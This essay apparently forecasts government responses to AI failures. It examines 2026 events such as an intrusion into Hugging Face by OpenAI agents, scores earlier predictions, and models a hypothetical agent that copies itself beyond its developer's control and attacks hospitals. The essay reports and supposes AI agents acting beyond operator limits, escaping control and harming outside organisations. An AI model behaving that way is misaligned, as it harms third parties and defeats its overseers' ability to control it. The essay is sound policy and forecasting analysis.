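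The advice of 16 October came from the federal standards institute, NIST, together with the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the advice defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. The advice also covers near misses and asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and to strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

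Outside Washington, officials mostly used powers they already had. OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face intrusion, and EU officials sent requests for information. Californian officials said the intrusion did not meet the state's legal threshold for reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Australia held a hearing, which is on the lowest rung. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October.

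### Which responses the intrusion caused

Some of these acts would have happened without the intrusion, and people had begun work on others before it.

Illinois enacted an AI law, SB 315, on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. A count of state laws passed in the second half of 2026 would include it, but it can't be a response to the intrusion. The intrusion could have affected the progress or wording of California's SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills on outside checks of AI systems, but it didn't prompt them, because legislators had introduced both in early 2025.

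The FTC's investigation has the same problem. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the investigation began before OpenAI's disclosure, while CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says only that it started "this summer". If Walker is right, the disclosure can't explain why the FTC opened the investigation, though it may explain why the FTC asked about security incidents in its October demands.

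Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the two. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it might not have applied to the intrusion. It covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model and the breach began inside a test. This mismatch suggests that the sponsors wrote much of the bill with other dangers in mind and used the intrusion to draw attention to it. Kingdon's theory would predict this, since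 he expects existing proposals to be attached to problems as they arise.

The FRONTIER Act is harder to date. Crowell & Moring say that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in June. But the House numbers its bills in order, and the act's number, H.R. 9925, is higher than the Kill Switch Act's, H.R. 9917, so he must have introduced it on or after 23 July. The June date probably belongs to an earlier draft of the bill under another name. A researcher who relied on the official date of introduction would wrongly conclude that the proposal came after the intrusion.

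The White House had also acted before July. In early June, Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to protect their networks against AI-powered attacks and invited AI companies to submit new models for voluntary testing. Later that week, according to Kahn and Forlini, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone, including its own staff, and the government lifted the controls two weeks later. These controls were the most forceful federal act against an AI company in this period, and they came before the intrusion, after the discovery of a weakness but before anyone had reported an attack.

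October's events had a different trigger. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the visa applications prompted the task force's demand for disclosure. The applications can't have prompted Trump to create the task force, because he did so four days before Anthropic told the State Department about them. The three agencies published their advice eight days after Anthropic told the department, so they had probably been working on it since the summer.

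The intrusion was only one of many causes of some government actions. The White House accord followed weeks of public warnings from the heads of AI companies about the speed of development. LaCasse reported that people who knew about the Senate's talks on a safety bill credited them to a researcher's resignation. The US–China channel came out of a summit that also dealt with trade. The EU's AI Act already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains, so OpenAI's notification was not a new policy. The state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions that lawsuit alongside the hacking incidents, but the suit has no obvious connection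 to them.

The House AI safety caucus has the best-documented link to the incidents, but it is one of the weakest responses because it has no power to impose anything. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the founders named the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosures in their announcement. Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans. The caucus plans to brief Congress quickly after future incidents and to promote bills.

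The incidents came so close together that a researcher should treat them as one shock, as with the accounting scandals of 2002. Otherwise a single law in 2027 could count as 30 successes. The period for counting responses could start on 21 July, when OpenAI confirmed its models' role.

### Comparison with the twelve earlier shocks

The Hugging Face intrusion would not qualify for the reference class in the hospital example, because nobody died and the public did not lose an essential service. Comparing it with the twelve American shocks is still useful, at least for the timing of executive acts.

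Seven of those twelve shocks led to a binding executive act within about two months. A forecaster who applied that rate directly to the AI incidents would have given a 58% chance of a binding act by late September. None came, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.58², or 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

One bad score doesn't discredit the base rate, because an outcome with a 58% chance fails to happen 42% of the time. The miss also has an obvious explanation. Most of the seven shocks left something urgent to stop, such as a poisonous drug on sale, reactors similar to the damaged one or oil in the water. But the Hugging Face intrusion was over by the time the public heard about it, and the agents responsible were in OpenAI's own laboratory.

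In July, an expert could have lowered the 58% forecast for that reason, or because the White House opposed binding AI rules. Two factors of 0.5 would have given a forecast of 26% and a much better score of 0.07. But anyone who chooses those factors now already knows what happened, so a proper test of expert adjustment needs factors that somebody wrote down in July.

Five of the earlier shocks had led to no binding executive act after two months. Of these, only Cambridge Analytica led to one later, when the FTC penalised Facebook 16 months after the scandal broke. The FTC is again the agency with an open investigation, and if it took equally long this time, an order against OpenAI would come in late 2027.

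### Predictions from before July 2026

We can score a prediction fairly only if we know it was published before the intrusion and it is clear enough to check. Few predictions about AI incidents meet both conditions.

In *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"* (April 2022), Kidd asked almost exactly the question this method is meant to answer. He defined a warning shot as an event that widely signals a coming AI catastrophe without being one. He asked whether governments' reactions to COVID-19 and Hiroshima were a good guide to how they would react to such an event, and whether a warning shot might set off a strategic race. But he made no predictions to score.

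The best-known expectation was that policymakers would act on AI only after an event like the Three Mile Island accident. Kahn and Forlini reported on 22 July that some security experts had thought nothing less would create enough public pressure. Kahn and Forlini gave no names or dates and wrote after the disclosure, so this can't count as an advance prediction. The comparison is also ambiguous about timing. After Three Mile Island, the regulator acted within two months, but the first statute that arguably counts as a response took 15 months. On the statute's timetable, an AI statute would arrive around October 2027.

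Two earlier essays on an effective altruism forum took opposite sides. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that a concrete incident could make pauses, deployment limits and mandatory oversight "discussable". Members of Congress were discussing such measures by September, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban AI superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. But nearly any policy is discussable after an incident, and the essay gives no probability. It also allows that the response could be good or bad, so almost no outcome would contradict it.

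*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* expresses doubt that such incidents will rescue anyone. In the comments, a reader quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that many Americans turned against vaccines after COVID-19. The record so far fits the sceptics' expectations better than the optimists', but neither side set a deadline or said which responses would prove it wrong.

The 2023 Metaculus workshop came closer to a real forecast. Its participants thought meaningful US policy action on AI before 2027 was unlikely, but more likely if an AI incident happened first. The first prediction looks right so far, unless the June executive order counts as meaningful. We can't test the second with a single year, because we would need to compare years with and without an incident.

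The only numbers come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Two Manifold markets used the Metaculus question about a federal AI safety statute or executive order in 2026. The larger one stood at 23% in February, according to a list on Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, and at 26% in May. The other, which very few people traded, stood at 37% in January. A page from May, *US enacts AI safety bill before 2027*, shows a price of 72.5% against a comprehensive safety law, implying a 27.5% chance of one. In April 2025, Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* priced several kinds of law that might pass by 3 January 2027.

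None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so the scores below are provisional. They assume that the federal government adopts no qualifying measure in the remaining weeks.

| Prediction | Date | Probability | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal AI safety requirement in 2026 (small market) | January 2026 | 37% | 0.137 |
| Same question (larger market) | February 2026 | 23% | 0.053 |
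| Same question (larger market) | May 2026 | 26% | 0.068 |
| Comprehensive AI safety law before 2027 | May 2026 | 27.5% | 0.076 |
| Law limiting AI models above a certain size | April 2025 | 13% | 0.017 |
| Law grouping AI applications by risk, with different rules for each | April 2025 | 48% | 0.230 |
| Law increasing liability for harm from AI | April 2025 | 47% | 0.221 |

The traders who expected little from Congress did well, and the forecasts of 48% and 47% look much too high. But if the president signed a qualifying order on 30 December, the May forecast of 26% would score 0.55 instead of 0.068. The task force's 9 October demand should not count, because it was a statement and the question requires a statute or an executive order.

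These scores are weak evidence of how well people forecast responses to a shock. People in these markets were forecasting what would happen over the whole year, with or without an incident, rather than what the government would do if AI agents broke into another company. A constant forecast of 0% would have beaten all of these scores.

We can't tell whether the intrusion changed people's forecasts. The nearest comparison is between the 26% in May and the 21% that Metaculus forecasters gave in July. But these figures come from different platforms, less of the year was left in July, and the July figure could date from before or after the intrusion.

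Other forecasts have later deadlines. In February 2026, Manifold's traders gave an 83% chance that the US would require incident reporting by 2028, an 82% chance that it would require testing, and a 49% chance that it would require a licence to develop the most advanced models. The Metaculus forecast of 35% for mandatory safety checks runs until January 2029. The incident reporting forecast could be hard to score even after its deadline, because traders may disagree about whether a demand without penalties is a "requirement". The expert interviews by McCaslin and colleagues can't be scored, because they were about a disaster with more than a million deaths.

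Some experts made predictions in the first days after OpenAI's disclosure, when they knew about the intrusion but not how governments would respond. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the intrusion might not prompt regulation by itself but added to earlier alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford thought governments were more likely to restrict openly available models with strong hacking abilities than to encourage them. Both views are reasonable, but neither has a deadline. A small rewrite would make Trager's a usable forecast: "There is a 20% chance that by 31 December 2027 the US government will legally restrict the release of at least one open model because of its hacking ability." The 20% is invented, but anyone could check after that date whether the government had imposed such a restriction.

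### Whether the response was substantial

Commentators disagree about how much governments did, partly because they apply different standards.

Hoefer makes the strongest case that the response matters, arguing that incident reporting became a concrete part of federal AI policy within days and that this may matter more than the visa applications. A collection of reports would show which controls fail repeatedly and give insurers, courts and legislators real events to reason from. Curi similarly describes the FTC's investigation as one of several ways the administration has been firm with AI companies.

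GovAI, a research group on AI governance, was more critical in September. It noted that the public had learned about the incidents from companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already required reports. The EU's rules didn't require an independent investigation, and California's hadn't required a report at all. The October advice addresses some of these criticisms by covering near misses, incidents during testing and the preservation of evidence. But the agencies published only recommendations, and GovAI had asked for legal duties. The security executive adds in TechRadar that the advice is written for AI developers and does little for outside organisations that their agents attack.

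The federal responses could also undermine one another. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report records what failed and when engineers knew about it, which is what a plaintiff or regulator would want. The task force is asking companies to report more while the FTC is collecting documents that it could use against them in court. Companies might respond by writing less down. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and honestly.

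People who fear human extinction from AI use a much higher standard. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that supports halting the development of more advanced AI, counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action against that danger. The essay mentions an event from July 2026, so it is not an advance prediction, but its useful criteria include whether the event is sudden and shocking, whether people blame AI for it, and whether it turns them against further AI development. The Hugging Face intrusion was sudden, and OpenAI itself confirmed the cause, but few members of the public felt any effect.

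The same essay predicts that alarm about AI-assisted cyberattacks will turn into support for using AI in defence. OpenAI's policy paper fits this prediction well. It discusses the intrusion and then proposes, among other measures, giving advanced AI to people who defend computer systems. By the essay's standard, even the Kill Switch Act would probably be a failure, since companies could keep developing more powerful models. So forecasters should not treat a judgment that the response was inadequate as evidence that there was no response.

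*Warning shots*, another post from after the intrusion, argues that AI belongs in a different reference class from past disasters because a single AI incident could kill everyone. This matters to a forecast only if officials believe it too. Some do, including Sanders, who has called for AI to be treated as a national emergency. The White House has so far been more concerned with keeping development fast. If that changed, the historical base rate would become less relevant, and the forecaster would need to adjust for the change explicitly.

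It is also arguably too early to judge. The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after its 15 October meeting, to finish its work. The new Congress meets in January, with Democrats holding 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to avoid being blocked in the Senate. Overriding a veto would be harder, because it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting and kill switches might have that much support, and suggests that Congress could also attach AI provisions to must-pass bills.

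The twelve earlier shocks show how little the absence of a law means at this stage. If the 737 MAX case counts, six of them led to a safety statute within 24 months, but only the thalidomide law came within four and a half months, the time between OpenAI's disclosure and early December. Suppose a forecaster had given a 50% chance of a law in July, and one in six such laws would have passed by now. The updated chance is then

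(0.5 × 5/6) ÷ (0.5 × 5/6 + 0.5) = 45%

A forecaster who started at 31% would now be at 27%. Waiting longer would be more informative, because four of the six laws came within 18 months. If Congress has passed nothing by January 2028, the same calculation lowers the 50% to 25%.

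## Forecasting the response to a much more serious AI failure

Nobody died in the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI could shut down the agents responsible. A forecaster may also have to forecast how governments would respond to a far worse failure. Suppose the agent in the hospital attack copies itself onto computers its developer doesn't control. It keeps disabling hospitals for months, nobody manages to stop it, and 10,000 Americans die. The question is still whether Congress will enact a qualifying AI safety statute within 24 months.

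### Beyond the range of past cases

None of the twelve American shocks was this large. The deadliest for Americans, the elixir of 1937, killed a little over 100 of them. Using these cases to forecast the response to the severe attack is extrapolation, which means applying a pattern outside the range of observed cases.

Within that range, more harmful shocks seem to have been followed by laws more often. Four of the twelve shocks killed or maimed at least 100 people somewhere in the world (the elixir, thalidomide, Bhopal and the 737 MAX). Statutes followed three or four of these, but only two or three of the other eight. However, three of the four happened before 1985, when Congress seems to have passed such laws more readily, so we can't tell how much the harm mattered. The Texas City explosion, which killed more than 500 people, apparently led to no such law.

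Even if harm does matter, more of it could affect the chance of a law in several ways. The chance might keep rising until a law is close to certain. It might level off, because members of Congress can disagree about who should bear the new duties no matter how many people have died. It might even fall, if the emergency takes up all of the government's time. The evidence from small shocks fits all three equally well.

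After most of the twelve shocks, the immediate danger ended within weeks or months, so Congress could take its time. If the loss of control lasts and the agent is still attacking hospitals, a law passed in month 20 may come too late to help. A client who cares about stopping the harm needs a question with a much shorter deadline, such as whether the government will order a shutdown within 30 days. The worst catastrophes could also leave no working legislature to pass a law. The forecaster should estimate the probability of that separately, because readers would wrongly take a "no" to mean that Congress had considered a law and declined to pass it.

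### Whether great harm brings strong regulation

People disagree about how governments would respond to an AI warning shot. Many expect that enough harm will force governments to regulate. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the American response could even be too strong, because a crackdown may be the only option left if officials haven't prepared milder measures.

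Their evidence comes from 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. A senior White House adviser then suggested making developers prove models safe before release, as drug companies must, and in June the government cut off access to Anthropic's newest models. This shows that an administration opposed to regulation can change course within weeks, but not that deaths would lead to a lasting law, because nobody had died and the restrictions ended the same month.

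Hiroshima is a better historical test because it is one of the few events of the right scale, although it fits the class only loosely, since it was a deliberate act of war rather than a failure. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes the American law that followed in 1946, which gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material and prohibited the exchange of information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy. Congress passed the law within a year of the bombing, and few governments have taken such complete control of a technology.

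The attempt at a treaty failed. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports one explanation for the failure, that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Governments did not agree on the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968. The response to Hiroshima therefore supports forecasting a high probability of a statute and a low probability of a quick treaty.

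### Whether governments would respond weakly

Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), takes the opposite view in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. Soares is an AI researcher who fears that advanced AI will cause human extinction. He argues that if governments could not ban gain-of-function research after COVID-19, they won't manage the harder task of restraining AI. Such research can make viruses more dangerous, and he thinks few people have much to gain from it, whereas AI has enormous economic forces behind it.

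Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky repeat the argument in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that even a small chance that a laboratory leak had killed millions should have justified a ban on the riskiest work.

Governments responded strongly to COVID-19 on some rungs of the ladder and almost not at all on others. They closed borders and schools and spent huge sums on relief and vaccines, but did little about laboratory research, which is the response Soares cares about. Yudkowsky and Soares note that by 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, but that would be too late to count as a "yes" under a 24-month deadline.

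Readers of Soares's post raised two good objections. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that COVID-19 is only one example and that governments sometimes fail at an easy task but succeed at a harder one. Another reader suggested that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. The second objection is that officials who believed the virus came from animals had no reason to treat the pandemic as a warning about laboratories.

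In a third reply, which supports Soares, a reader recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. His examples included human cloning and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which had good substitutes. Many companies and governments want advanced AI, so these bans are poor precedents for banning it. They are less informative about lighter duties such as testing or incident reporting.

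One reader put the chance of government action aimed at reducing extinction risk from AI at about 20%, and the chance of action that meaningfully reduced it at 5–10%. Two others put the chance of a warning shot ever happening at 75% and under 10%. Nobody can score these forecasts because none of the readers set a deadline or defined the response precisely, but the estimates show how much people with similar concerns can disagree.

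### Whether they would respond to the wrong problem

Yudkowsky and Soares also think a strong response might miss the danger that worries them most. They think a superintelligent AI would leave no survivors, so any disaster that serves as a warning must come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a bioweapon, AI companies could argue that the world needs better AI to defend against pandemics, or that a smarter model would have noticed that the terrorist was tricking it.

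Yudkowsky and Soares use the Iraq War as their historical example. After terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, the US government overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some officials had wanted to do so for years, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. This fits Kingdon's theory that people attach existing proposals to new problems. Yudkowsky and Soares also see some hope in this precedent, because politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster to win support for a ban.

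But within ten weeks of the attacks, Congress had also passed a law that made the federal government responsible for airport screening, which dealt directly with how the attackers had got onto the planes. So the case shows that one large shock can produce several strong responses, some relevant and some not. It doesn't show that an irrelevant response, such as the war, replaces the relevant one.

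For the severe hospital attack, a forecaster should list the proposals that already have powerful supporters, including those that have little to do with AI safety. The government might impose sanctions on a country that hosts copies of the agent, pay for military AI that hunts it, or make hospitals replace their computers. None of these would count as a "yes", so the chance of some drastic response can be close to 100% while the chance of this particular statute is much lower.

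### Whether political will can grow without a disaster

Some AI safety campaigners believe that governments could act before AI kills anyone. They argue that concern about AI has been growing for years and that job losses could turn voters against the technology even if no system escapes control.

There is good evidence for a modest version of this claim. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes laws that California and New York adopted in late 2025, though neither state had suffered an AI catastrophe. Both laws require large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents. Three months before California adopted its law, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state to consider evidence from modelling, simulations and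 adversarial testing, as well as from harm that had already happened. The report covers what governments should do, but California's law shows that at least one government was willing to act early.

Vermeer gives an older example. In the early 1970s, scientists discovered how to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that modified microbes could cause cancer. Researchers voluntarily paused the riskiest experiments. In 1975, about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed how the work could safely resume. Official US guidelines reflected their recommendations. However, the restraint came from a small scientific community with little money at stake, unlike AI companies today.

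Political will can also speed up a dangerous technology. One reader of Soares's post cites the atomic bomb, which Western governments raced to build after scientists convinced them it was possible. A forecaster who sees officials taking AI more seriously should check whether they are proposing limits on AI or larger budgets for developing it.

If this fourth expectation is right, the effect of a shock would also change, because Congress might already have passed a law before the severe attack. A second law would then be harder to predict from cases in which the first law came after the shock.

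### How AI differs from earlier technologies

Hatz finds that researchers name the same differences between AI and nuclear technology: software is harder to monitor than physical material, progress is faster, private companies dominate, and countries don't agree on the risks. She argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, warnings and bold ideas. That is a fair defence of learning from the history of a very different technology, but it doesn't justify counting past outcomes to get a base rate, which requires cases that resemble the one being forecast.

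Rapid change in AI should favour measures that officials can adopt quickly. A statute about today's models may be out of date before it takes effect, and treaties take even longer. Rapid change therefore raises the forecast for executive orders and lowers it for treaties. It could also make a statute more likely if new incidents keep happening before legislators lose interest.

Forecasts for statutes and treaties should be lower when the cause of the failure is disputed. A virus designed with an AI system's help may carry no sign of that help, and investigators still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The severe hospital attack would be easier to trace if the developer had kept good logs. Executive orders depend less on agreement about the facts. For example, in June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's models while it and the company were still arguing over how serious a newly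 found weakness was.

Vermeer wrote in 2024 that catastrophic risks from AI were less concrete than those from nuclear weapons. He thought AI might never inspire the public fear that came from the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, images of later weapons tests, and accidents such as Chernobyl. That was a reason to expect weaker action on AI at the time. But an AI failure that killed 10,000 people would make the danger concrete, so a forecaster should not lower the estimate of the government response because the risks seemed less concrete beforehand.

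Strategic rivalry mainly lowers the chance of a treaty. Hatz reports an argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, governments adopted the nuclear controls they were willing to accept, not the most foolproof ones available. Rivalry may therefore weaken an agreement as well as delay it. It can also make governments more willing to restrict foreign access to powerful models, and give them a reason not to slow their own companies.

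Governments that use a technology themselves rarely want to give it up. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended private ownership of nuclear material, but the government kept building bombs. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that intelligence agencies or the military, which tend to favour secrecy and central control, could take over AI policy in a crisis if civilian agencies aren't ready. Government use of AI should therefore lower the forecast for a general ban and raise it for state control. It should have little effect on the forecast for reporting duties, because these need not limit what the military can do.

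The last difference is that anyone with the files can copy an AI model. Vermeer's closest parallel is encryption, software that scrambles messages. The US government restricted its export, but the code spread anyway, and the constitutional protection of free speech made the restrictions legally doubtful. This is evidence that such rules fail, but the government did adopt them. The ease of copying should therefore lower the estimated probability that a shutdown order will work much more than the probability that officials will issue one.

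Copying also makes a treaty harder to verify. Some of the researchers Hatz reviewed think governments could solve this by monitoring the advanced chips that AI systems need. That would help governments detect the training of large new models, but it might not help them detect an escaped agent that can run on ordinary computers.

The table gives the likely direction of each adjustment. These are judgments, and some of them overlap, so nobody should multiply five separate factors.

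| Difference | Executive order | Statute | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Up | Unclear | Down |
| Disputed cause | Little change | Down | Down |
| Strategic rivalry | Up for controls on foreign access | Down for limits on developers | Down |
| Government use | Up for state control, down for a general ban | Down for a ban, little change for reporting | Down |
| Copyable systems | Little change in adoption, less effect | Little change in adoption, less effect | Down, but less so for rules on chips |

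### Emergency powers that already exist

After a severe attack, officials would probably start with the powers and plans they already have.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, Zhang and colleagues report. That September, a technical committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and cover four phases from prevention to recovery. Zhang and colleagues still consider China's preparations underdeveloped, because most of its rules address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. In March 2026, the government's new five-year plan called for developing monitoring and emergency response, according to The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global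 tech volatility* (2026). The 2025 plan is therefore a reason to expect a faster and better organised first response from China, but not any particular new law.

The European and American state rules mostly require companies to tell officials what happened:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
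| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers of the most powerful models who don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. California decided that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below its threshold, but an agent killing hospital patients would clearly exceed it. A company's report makes a government response more likely by giving officials early evidence of the cause.

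The most powerful tool the US government has ready for an AI emergency was designed for other purposes. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how the June export controls on Anthropic's models worked. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The June letter barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone.

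The episode raises the forecast probability of a fast executive order after a severe attack. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented, so a forecaster writing in May would have found no earlier example.

But the same letter might not work again. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers who use software on an American company's servers, and Rozenshtein notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the rules exempt software that is already widely available, which could protect models that anyone can download. The order also depended on the company obeying it and running the models on its own servers. In the severe attack, copies of the agent run on computers that no single company controls.

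It's harder to say how existing powers affect the chance that Congress passes a statute. Officials could tell Congress they already have the authority they need. But if a court blocked an emergency order, or the order failed to stop the agent, Congress would have a stronger reason to act. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to set standards and a proper procedure if the government wants to switch models on and off.

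### Writing the forecast

No single reference class is good enough here, so the forecaster should show several side by side. The second class below adds Texas City to the four most harmful of the twelve shocks. In the fourth class, the laws of 1946 and 2001 count as successes, and COVID-19 counts as a failure because Congress put no obvious new safety duty on laboratories within 24 months.

| Reference class | Statute within 24 months | Main weakness |
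|---|---|---|
| Twelve American shocks | 5 to 7 of 12 (42–58%) | Most did far less harm |
| Five shocks with at least 100 people killed or maimed | 3 to 4 of 5 (60–80%) | Four happened before 1985 |
| Seven shocks since 2010 | 1 to 2 of 7 (14–29%) | Only one killed more than 11 people |
| Hiroshima, September 11 and COVID-19 | 2 of 3 (67%) | Hand-picked, and none was an accident like this one |

The midpoints of the four classes are 50%, 70%, 21% and 67%, and their average is 52%. Someone who thinks Congress's recent record no longer applies after 10,000 deaths could drop the third class and get 62%. Someone who distrusts the two classes chosen for their severity could drop those and get 36%. The classes share several cases, so they are not independent evidence. A reasonable forecast is about 50%, with a wide range, compared with 31% to 40% for the original hospital attack.

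The lower rungs need separate forecasts because the evidence for them is much stronger. The figures below are illustrative judgments. Each range covers the answers a sensible person could reach with a different reference class or adjustment.

| Response to the severe attack | Forecast | Range | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal inquiry within two months | 98% | 95–99% | Inquiries followed much smaller AI incidents in 2026 |
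| Binding federal order within two months | 85% | 65–95% | Seven of the twelve shocks led to one, and here the harm is still going on |
| Statute within 24 months | 50% | 25–80% | The reference classes disagree |
| Binding AI safety treaty that the US joins within 24 months | 5% | 1–20% | Quick treaties are rare, and rivalry makes one less likely |

A client can act on some of these forecasts without knowing what Congress will do. For example, a hospital that depends on AI services should plan for a sudden order to switch them off.

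The forecaster should also write down in advance which early signs would change the numbers, since after a catastrophe it will be tempting to treat every dramatic event as a reason to expect a law. The most useful signs would be these:

- Independent investigators confirm the agent's role within a few weeks. This raises every forecast, especially for the statute and the treaty.
- Officials blame a hostile country. This lowers the chance of new duties on American developers and raises the chance of sanctions or military spending.
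- The first draft bills put the duties on hospitals. This lowers the forecast for the statute as defined, even if Congress is clearly going to pass something.
- Leading AI companies support a particular bill. This raises the forecast for the statute, although the companies may have weakened the bill first.
- A court blocks the first emergency order. This lowers the chance of similar orders and may raise the chance of a statute.
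- The United States and China exchange evidence through the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. This raises the forecast for a treaty, but only from a very low starting point.
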